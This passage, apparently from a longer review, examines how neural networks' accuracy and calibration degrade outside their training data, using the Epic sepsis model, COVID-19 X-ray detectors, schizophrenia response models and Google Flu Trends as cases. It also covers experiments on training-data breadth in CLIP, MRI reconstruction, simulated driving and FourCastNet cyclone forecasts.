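Hein's theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It is more relevant to a model that takes raw measurements as input, where a broken sensor or a wrong unit can produce a number far outside the usual range. The theorem is about scaling every feature together, but the same reasoning usually works for a single feature that goes far out of range.

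Network design also affects confidence on inputs far from the training data. Many recent networks, including most language models, use layer normalisation or a variant of it, which rescales the signals inside the network separately for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that this keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't approach 100% in the way Hein and colleagues described. Batch normalisation, which rescales using averages from the training data, doesn't guarantee this. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. They proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its output, averaged over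 random starting weights, within a fixed limit for every possible input. Without one, the average output has no limit for some training sets. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a difference of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 99.995%.

Kang and colleagues studied inputs that are unfamiliar in content or style, not in size. For example, they trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on sketches, blurred pictures or photographs of new subtypes of the same objects. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a classifier to tell it apart from the training data, much as Ben-David and colleagues do to estimate divergence. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved closer to the "optimal constant solution" as the inputs became less familiar. This is the best prediction one can make without seeing the input. For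 a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the network's biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored.

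The supporting theory covers two-class deep ReLU networks without biases, though one result allows them in the last layer. It also assumes that input vectors have length at most 1, which explains why both findings can be true of the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the score by 100. An unfamiliar input might get a score of 0.1, which means a confidence of 52%, but multiplying that input by 100 would give a score of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%.

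The drift does not always occur. Kang and colleagues did not find it with images of digits altered on purpose to fool the network, or when a network estimated age from photographs of faces with added speckled noise. The age estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images. For the one text dataset, a set of Amazon reviews, the team kept only the out-of-distribution reviews that the model got wrong, and wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway.

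Even where the drift occurs, it doesn't guarantee low confidence. If 95% of the scans in a narrow training set show healthy patients, a model that falls back on the constant guess for an unfamiliar scan will still give a 95% chance that the patient is healthy. A fall in confidence doesn't ensure calibration either. If a model's confidence falls from 95% to 70% on sketches while its accuracy falls from 95% to 40%, the model becomes overconfident by 30 percentage points.

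### The benchmark of 2019

Most input changes in practice, such as a blurrier camera or a different mix of users, are milder than those in the theorems. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) first measured on a large scale how such changes affect calibration. They compared seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network, including plain softmax, temperature scaling and averaging over ten separately trained networks. For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity.

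Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions became stronger, whichever method was used. Better calibration on undistorted test pictures did not usually mean better calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on the original test set and under slight distortion, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortion increased. The averaged networks held up best on the distorted pictures, though their calibration also got worse. Networks with twice as many filters were no better than the standard ones under medium or strong distortion.

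On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an approximate Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits but gave by far the best probabilities once the team rotated or moved the digits far enough. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy on ordinary digits would have rejected it. The same method was hard to get working on larger datasets. When the team gave the digit networks pictures that weren't digits, most of the methods still produced highly confident answers.

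The results for text look more like the drift that Kang and colleagues later described. The team trained a network to sort messages from ten newsgroups, then tested it on messages from ten other newsgroups and on sentences from an unrelated collection. With most methods, predictions were most certain on the familiar newsgroups and least certain on the unrelated sentences. But only the averaged networks gave consistently less certain predictions on the other newsgroups than on the familiar ones, so the milder shift was harder to notice from the model's probabilities.

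Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, which they trained on 37 million examples. To imitate how categories appear and disappear over time, they replaced some of the category codes in the test data with random ones. The model's Brier score got worse as they replaced more codes, despite the very large training set. On the changed data, the score was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

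## Narrowly trained models that failed outside their training data

The researchers created most of the shifts in those experiments themselves, by adding blur or scrambling codes. Models have also failed after real changes of hospital, patient group or year. A model for sepsis and another for influenza were already in use when outsiders showed how large their errors were. Researchers caught two other failures in testing, one in programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays and one in models for predicting who would respond to schizophrenia drugs.

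### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis. Epic fitted the model, a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, to records from three US health systems. Several times an hour, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 based on vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other entries in the patient's record. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

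In a validation study published in 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital, which was not in the training data. They got an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the university's article about the study, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of these cases, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

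*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not unusual. Results differed between sites by far more than chance would explain.

One cause was how Epic had labelled the data. It counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh pointed out that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so it could get a case right because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

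In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much late predictions affected the model's score. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, each time leaving out more of the late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
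| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital and the model are the same in every row, yet the AUROC varies by 0.40, twice the gap between Epic's highest figure and the Michigan result. Different timing rules could therefore explain that whole gap, even if the model worked equally well everywhere. Singh made the same point, adding that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. The AUROC also drops in the last row partly because the task is harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that had no information about clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51.

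A model's performance can depend on the patients as well as the labels. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill. The training records, which came from three health systems, may have contained too few such patients, but the model would also do worse if sepsis in very ill patients is hard to predict whatever the training data.

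Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 findings, saying the Michigan team had used a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before it starts using the model. The first objection is weak because the AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, and Kamran and colleagues note that Epic itself recommended thresholds between 5 and 8. The second objection is more serious, because fitting the model to Michigan's patients might have changed how it ranked them.

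The 2021 study is one of the few in this section that measured calibration, and it found the model's calibration poor.

### A version fitted to each hospital

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which a hospital can fit to its own past patients. Epic replaced the logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees and trained the new model on a clinical definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3) instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

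In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each fitted it locally. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold at the score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
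|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version ranked patients better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to those from outside evaluators. But scores still aren't comparable between hospitals. A Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss far more cases than Emory does, even though both hospitals had fitted the model to their own patients.

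The real performance may be somewhat lower than these figures. On Epic's advice, the team left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. At Michigan that removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The hospitals were also acting on the model's alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals switched versions.

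It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from local fitting, since Epic changed the labels and the type of model at the same time. The best evidence is *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested the second version without local fitting on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC, calculated from each patient's highest score, was 0.86, well inside the range of the four locally fitted systems. That suggests the new labels and model accounted for much of the improvement, though a fair test would compare fitted and unfitted versions at the same hospital.

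Tuttle and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on how predictions are scored. The highest-score method uses only the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the whole stay for everyone else, so it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later get sepsis. When the team instead assessed hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

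Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, got much better hour-to-hour results with a locally trained model. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the same region, trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023. The researchers then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters from 2024, so it couldn't influence treatment. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.84. The two teams pooled their predictions differently, and Tuttle and colleagues say the results aren't directly comparable, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.62 may not reflect a large benefit from local data.

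Dutta and colleagues also measured expected calibration error (ECE). It was 0.05 under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, and 0.06 and 0.07 under two others. These errors are large given how rare sepsis was. Only 2.9% of encounters involved it under Sepsis-3, and a forecast of 2.9% for every patient would have had an ECE of zero. Dutta and colleagues warn that the scores aren't probabilities, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. The locally fitted model ranked this hospital group's patients well, but its scores would mislead a doctor who read them as risks.

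### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported that deep networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They needed images quickly, and often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) found that such detectors appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues used methods that show which parts of an image influence a network's answer, and found that the detectors relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease.

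The way researchers had collected the images made this almost inevitable, as with the blood test that compared older patients with university students. Suppose every positive image comes from hospital A and every negative one from hospital B, and the two hospitals print different lettering in the corner. A detector that learned only the lettering would score perfectly on held-back images from A and B, but no better than chance at a third hospital, where all patients get the same lettering.

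The two-hospital dataset in this example is broader than a dataset from hospital A alone, but it is worse for training. If hospital A had supplied both the positive and the negative images, its lettering would have told the network nothing about the disease. A later comparison of real datasets fits this reasoning. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks built to detect one kind of shortcut each, and checked whether they could separate positive from negative images. They could do it from sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open-access dataset that computer scientists had put together. They found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, one of which came from a single site. (A dataset can pass these tests and still contain a shortcut that nobody has built a detector for.)

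DeGrave and colleagues add that testing at an outside hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises when a patient is lying down will do fairly well at many of them, but it would miss patients who have the disease and are well enough to stand.

Most of these failures seem to have been discovered before the detectors were used on patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable models, and gives shortcuts such as text on the image and the patient's position as a major reason. It also notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. The findings of DeGrave and colleagues cover accuracy and what the networks relied on, but not how confident the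 detectors were in their wrong answers.

### Who responds to antipsychotic drugs

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, and psychiatrists would like to know in advance whom they will help. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), Adam Chekroud and colleagues used data from several clinical trials to test whether models could predict this. A model could predict outcomes accurately in the trial it was trained on, but did no better than chance in the others. Training on several trials together didn't improve predictions for the trial left out.

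*WHY VALIDATION MATTERS*, an earlier conference abstract by Chekroud (2018), describes the approach in more detail. It covers five trials with 1,511 patients in total and 125 facts recorded about each patient at the start, including age, symptom ratings, vital signs and blood tests. The models were penalised regressions that predicted whether a patient's score on a standard symptom scale would fall by at least 25% in four weeks. Each trial recruited at several sites, so even the models trained on a single trial had data from more than one clinic.

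Overfitting is an obvious possible explanation, since each trial had about 300 patients and the models used 125 predictors. That is about 0.4 predictors per patient, a higher ratio than in any of the simulations by Bai and colleagues. Pooling four trials would reduce it to about 0.1, so if a shortage of patients were the only problem, pooling should have improved the predictions noticeably.

*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that the choice of predictors matters more than the number of patients. Models trained on 384 patients with 33 informative predictors generalized to new patients. When the researchers added many uninformative predictors, the models failed even with 1,414 patients. If so, pooling might have worked better with fewer predictors.

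Some models have also worked on a trial they weren't trained on. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) used two trials, one with 594 people with established schizophrenia and one with 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. Models trained on either trial predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients who did and didn't reach remission) of 63.5% to 65.7%, where guessing would give 50%. They had scored 62.4% to 69% within their own trials, so they lost little accuracy on the other one. They did almost as well with only eight or nine predictors.

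The two studies predicted different outcomes, so this doesn't refute the *Science* paper. Remission means having few symptoms at the end, so people who start with mild symptoms are more likely to reach it, and a model can use that pattern in any trial. A 25% improvement is measured from each person's starting point, which removes much of this advantage. Both results could be right if records taken at the start of a trial are useful for predicting how ill people will be later but of very little use for predicting how much they will improve.

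The *Science* paper's conclusions are about accuracy. A model that can't rank patients is calibrated only if it gives every patient a probability close to the overall response rate, like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The models in the two-trial study were moderately well calibrated for remission.

None of these models was in routine use, but if nobody had tested them on a second trial, the results from the first trial would have looked like a good reason to start using one.

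### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the number of people who searched for certain terms to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. It was meant to match the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually arrive about two weeks late. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points from a few flu seasons, and built the model on 45 terms. The service was public, and people often cited it as an exemplary use of big data.

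*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the record of Google Flu Trends. The first version missed the flu pandemic of 2009, which didn't follow the usual winter pattern. Google updated the model that year, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season they were more than double the CDC's figure. Google's average error was 56% larger than that of a simple model that used only older CDC data and the time of year.

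The first version failed because it had so many search terms and so few seasons. If one unrelated term in a million happened to rise and fall with the flu, 50 million terms would include 50 of them, more than the model used. The engineers had noticed the problem and removed terms about high school basketball, which is also a winter activity. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the original model was partly detecting winter. It failed when flu came at another time of year.

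The later overestimates probably had a different cause. Lazer and colleagues suspect Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both would increase searches about flu without any more flu. This is concept shift, since the same number of searches no longer meant the same amount of illness. Many people instead blamed alarming news coverage for making healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed in the 2012–13 season, but point out that the errors had lasted for more than two years and that earlier scares had not caused such errors.

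Their evidence for this is indirect. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so the team used another Google tool to find searches that tracked the CDC data. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

Google Flu Trends gave a single number each week with no probability attached, so calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply. The nearest equivalent is whether its errors balanced out, and they didn't. An unbiased model would have been too high in about 54 of the 108 weeks. One week's error also helped to predict the next week's, so anyone who compared the estimates with the CDC's figures as they came in could have corrected much of the bias. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the older CDC data gave an average error 25% smaller than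 using the CDC data alone, so the searches did contain useful information about flu even while the service was badly wrong.

### Whether broader data would have helped

In all four cases, people trusted a model because of a result from the same places, trials or years as its training data, or from labels defined in the same way. Epic's model probably predicted billed sepsis about as well as the company reported, and an X-ray detector could separate the images in its two collections. The results weren't false, but people wrongly assumed they would hold for other hospitals or later years.

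These failures are much stronger evidence that narrowly trained models lose accuracy outside their training data than that they stay confident when they do. The 2021 sepsis study found both poor calibration and a poor AUROC, but most of the work on the original failures measured only accuracy or ranking.

More varied data would have helped in some of these cases, but only if it varied in the right way. Data from more hospitals might have improved Epic's first model for very ill patients, but the model would still have learned to predict billing codes. The X-ray detectors needed images of both infected and uninfected patients from each hospital. Adding hospitals that supplied only one group could have strengthened the shortcut, as happened with pooled pneumonia X-rays. Data from more flu seasons, including one with an outbreak outside winter, would have exposed the search terms in Google's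 model that, like those about basketball, tracked winter rather than flu. But data from past seasons could not have shown how people would search after Google changed its search engine.

The researchers tried broader data for schizophrenia, and it failed. Five trials is a small number, and fifty might reveal a pattern that five can't. But if symptom ratings and blood tests taken before treatment are weak predictors of who will improve, more trials that record the same things won't help much, and a model would need a different kind of measurement.

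## Experiments that vary how broad the training data is

The sepsis, X-ray, schizophrenia and flu models differed in their labels, design and tuning as well as their training data, so their failures don't show how much broader data alone would have helped. Researchers have tested this by training the same kind of model on different selections of data. Most measured accuracy or error, not confidence.

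### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. Out-of-distribution accuracy alone therefore can't separate a model that copes well with change from one that is simply better at the task. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that can. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

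effective robustness(f) = out-of-distribution accuracy(f) − β(in-distribution accuracy(f)),

where β is a curve fitted to a set of ordinary models. It gives the out-of-distribution accuracy one would expect from a model with f's in-distribution accuracy.

ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set. Most models trained on ImageNet are about 12 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions, is about 6 points less accurate. If a model trained on ImageNet falls from 75% to 63% and a CLIP model falls from 75% to 69%, the CLIP model has an effective robustness of 6 points.

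Taori's group and others found that models trained on a random part of a dataset are less accurate on both test sets but stay on the same curve relating the two accuracies. More data of the same kind therefore makes a model more accurate without adding effective robustness.

The measure is harder to interpret when models have different training sets. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage on the ImageNet test set that CLIP lacks, which may partly explain CLIP's smaller drop. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared models with many different training sets, so they used average accuracy on several shifted test sets instead of a fitted curve.

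### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in several ways. It was trained on far more images, which came from a different source and had captions instead of class labels. Its contrastive loss function rewarded the model for matching each image to its own caption. Users also classify images with it by writing prompts such as "a photo of a dog". Fang and colleagues tested these differences one at a time.

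To test the effect of the captions, they found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained one set of models on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's method, and another set on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same curve, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained model made the new models more accurate but did not increase their effective robustness.

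They also tried the reverse, removing nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They took a network pretrained on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

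The loss function and the prompts had little effect on robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet produced almost no effective robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with prompts, the wordings that seemed to increase robustness did so only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. For dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the same curve. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution.

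Feuer and colleagues provide further evidence that a model doesn't need an enormous training set to be robust. They trained an ordinary classifier on 2.4 million labelled pictures from four sources, and on a 100-class task it was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million. Their pictures were all chosen to fit those 100 classes, so the study compares a smaller, task-specific dataset with a huge general one.

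These experiments show convincingly that the choice of pictures matters, but they are weaker evidence that diversity is the reason. Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's training distribution as more diverse, but they compared whole datasets rather than varying diversity gradually. ImageNet and YFCC both draw heavily on Flickr, but they could still differ in many ways besides diversity.

### More classes or more pictures of each

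Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the diversity of the pretraining data by degrees and found that it made little difference. They pretrained networks on different sets of images, then fine-tuned each network on the same 129,809 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras to identify the animal from 182 classes. One test set had new pictures from the same cameras, and the other had pictures from cameras in other places.

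With the total fixed at 60,000 pretraining pictures, having four times as many classes gave the same effective robustness as having four times as many pictures per class. The same was true with 300,000 pictures. In another experiment, effective robustness also stayed the same when each of 16 broad classes was filled with pictures from 4 narrower classes instead of 12, with the total number of pictures unchanged.

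The number of pretraining pictures mattered more. Robustness fell with fewer pictures, though 25,000 still gave a clear benefit over no pretraining, while 5,000 gave none. More detailed labels also helped a little.

This doesn't contradict the finding that training on a random part of a dataset leaves models on the same curve, because that finding is about pictures from the distribution used to measure in-distribution accuracy. Here, that distribution is the wildlife photographs, and the pretraining pictures come from elsewhere. Adding pretraining pictures shows the model more scenes that the wildlife cameras never recorded, so it broadens the training data for this task.

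The selections were also quite varied, since even a quarter of ImageNet's classes covers a wide range of objects and backgrounds. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that more diversity adds very little beyond a certain level, and they note that their result would not hold for a dataset that repeated one image. They also warn that their main task may be unusual. On a satellite-image task, for example, pretrained models were no more robust than models trained from scratch with the same in-distribution accuracy.

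### One model for many scanners

The clearest evidence that breadth can help comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A scanner builds each image from a series of measurements. To shorten the scan, it can take only a quarter of them, and a neural network then reconstructs the image. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) asked whether a hospital should train a separate network for each kind of scan or one network for all of them.

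A single model for varied data could easily be a poor compromise. Suppose a method removes noise from images with a signal variance of 1, and can only multiply every measurement by one fixed number. The best number is 1/(1 + noise variance), which is 0.8 for a scanner with a noise variance of 0.25 and 0.5 for one with a noise variance of 1. If half the data comes from each scanner, the best single number is about 0.62. Compared with using each scanner's own best number, this raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.24 on the first scanner and from 0.50 to 0.53 on the second. A more flexible method can avoid this loss by estimating the noise in each image and adjusting to it.

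Lin and Heckel found that neural networks were flexible enough to learn several kinds of scan at once. They trained networks on knees, on brains and on both, and did the same with two types of image contrast and two magnet strengths. The joint networks did essentially as well on each kind of scan as the specialised ones. This held even when the joint networks had only half of the combined data, so extra examples don't explain it, and when one kind of scan was ten times rarer than the other. The main comparison used enough data that adding more would have made little difference to any of the networks. With very few scans, dividing them among several kinds might hurt performance more.

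Next they tested networks on kinds of scan missing from their training data. In one experiment they had six sets of knee scans, each with a different combination of scanner and contrast, and tested on brains. They compared networks trained on all six sets with networks trained on whichever single set worked best for brains. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer would not normally know which set that was. The broad networks still had higher effective robustness. They also did when the change was to a new contrast or a stronger magnet. (In image recognition, by contrast, mixing sources sometimes gives a worse model than the best source alone.)

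Lin and Heckel then trained networks on 13 datasets with about 413,000 image slices and tested them on four other datasets. These networks clearly outperformed networks trained only on the largest knee or brain dataset, and did equally well on the kind of scan those narrower networks were trained on. But they often did worse than networks trained on the target data itself.

The length of training also mattered. When Lin and Heckel trained a network on one type of brain scan and tested it on knees, its results on both improved for about 15 passes through the data. After that, its results on brains kept improving very slightly, while its results on knees got sharply worse. They call this distributional overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, performance also falls on new cases from the training population, so testing on those cases can reveal the problem. Here, a developer who ran only that test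 would see a reason to keep training. Stopping early can limit the damage with almost no loss of performance on the training population. For the networks trained on 13 datasets, Lin and Heckel stopped once the improvement on knee scans, a kind included in the training data, had become marginal.

### Driving in one, two or three environments

In the MRI experiments, broader training did not reduce performance on data like the narrow training set. In a simulated driving task, it reduced that performance slightly and improved performance in other conditions unevenly. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained a small network to steer using image features from BLIP-2, a broadly pretrained model that they left unchanged. The first version learned from rural roads on dry summer days. A second version also learned from rural roads at night, and a third from those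 two environments plus city streets by day. The table gives percentage driving scores for some of the test conditions.

| Test condition | One environment | Two environments | Three environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer day (home) | 100 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Rural winter day with snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |
| Rural summer night with animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| City summer day | 60.6 | 70.1 | (in training) |
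| City summer day with rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| City summer day with animals | 63.6 | not reported | 87.5 |

Each test had 100 drives, so differences of a few points may be chance. The largest gains came in the city once the training data included city streets, even though that data had no rain or animals. After rural nights were added, the score on city streets by day rose by almost 10 points, but the score on rural roads at night with animals fell by 5, even though that test more closely matched the added data.

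Mallak and Maalouf also trained a network from scratch on different numbers of recorded drives. They report that going from 5 drives to 14 raised the average score in unfamiliar conditions by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%. But the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. A network trained on 5 summer drives scored 52.4%, so about 7 points of the gain came from the change of season and fewer than 5 from the extra drives. A network trained on one autumn drive scored 51.5%, which was also higher than the score from 5 spring drives.

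Broad data unrelated to these roads brought a much bigger improvement. With the same 14 summer drives, networks that used features from broadly pretrained image models scored between 84.0% and 88.5%. The best of them, based on BLIP-2, took about 140 times as long to process each image as the network trained from scratch, which would be far too slow for a real car.

### Storms missing from the training data

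The experiments so far mostly added variety to the training data, but Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed one rare kind of event in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each forecast as the input for the next. It is usually trained on the years 1979 to 2015 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather.

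They removed every moment with a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5) anywhere in the world, which was about a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a second dataset by removing the same amount at random but keeping all the strong cyclones. A third dataset lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four datasets and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

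On ordinary global weather, the networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others. They also did as well on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones, and failed only at forecasting the intensity of strong ones. In ERA5, a Category 5 storm has a central pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa), and lower pressure means a stronger storm. These networks' training data included nothing below 988 hPa in the tropics, and their forecasts barely went below 980. If a storm was already stronger than that at the start of a forecast, they predicted it would weaken. The networks trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so having less data didn't cause the failure.

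This failure did not show up in the global scores because cyclones cover so little of the planet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that they occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. A developer who checked only the average error would have concluded that removing the strong storms did no harm.

FourCastNet gives a single forecast without a probability, but the team ran each of the five networks from 51 slightly different starting states, producing 255 forecasts per storm. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data reached Category 5, but none from networks trained without strong cyclones did. A forecaster who used the share of the second group's forecasts reaching Category 5 as a probability would have put Lee's chance of doing so at zero. In *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh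 and colleagues say the model confidently predicts mild conditions as a catastrophe approaches. Training five networks didn't reveal the problem, because all five had the same gap in their training data.

Storms from other oceans partly made up for the missing ones. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. Results were similar for the networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones. Both groups did worse overall than the networks trained on the full data, possibly because their training data had fewer strong storms of any kind.

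The networks trained without strong cyclones did much worse than those trained on the full data, even though both had the same design and were tested on the same storms. The general tendency of models like FourCastNet to underestimate extremes therefore can't explain the difference. The networks trained on the full data also underestimated the 20 storms, but only somewhat. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the record* that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures, which is milder than the worst of them. If researchers test it only on events that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too weak.

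The objection is stronger against broader claims that AI can't forecast unprecedented weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. In 2022, these models forecast record heat and cold on land better than the leading physics-based system at almost every lead time and record margin, though their advantage on wind records shrank as the records became more extreme. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 earlier studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and still concluded that physics-based models do better on record-breaking events, though the evidence was narrower than for other extremes.

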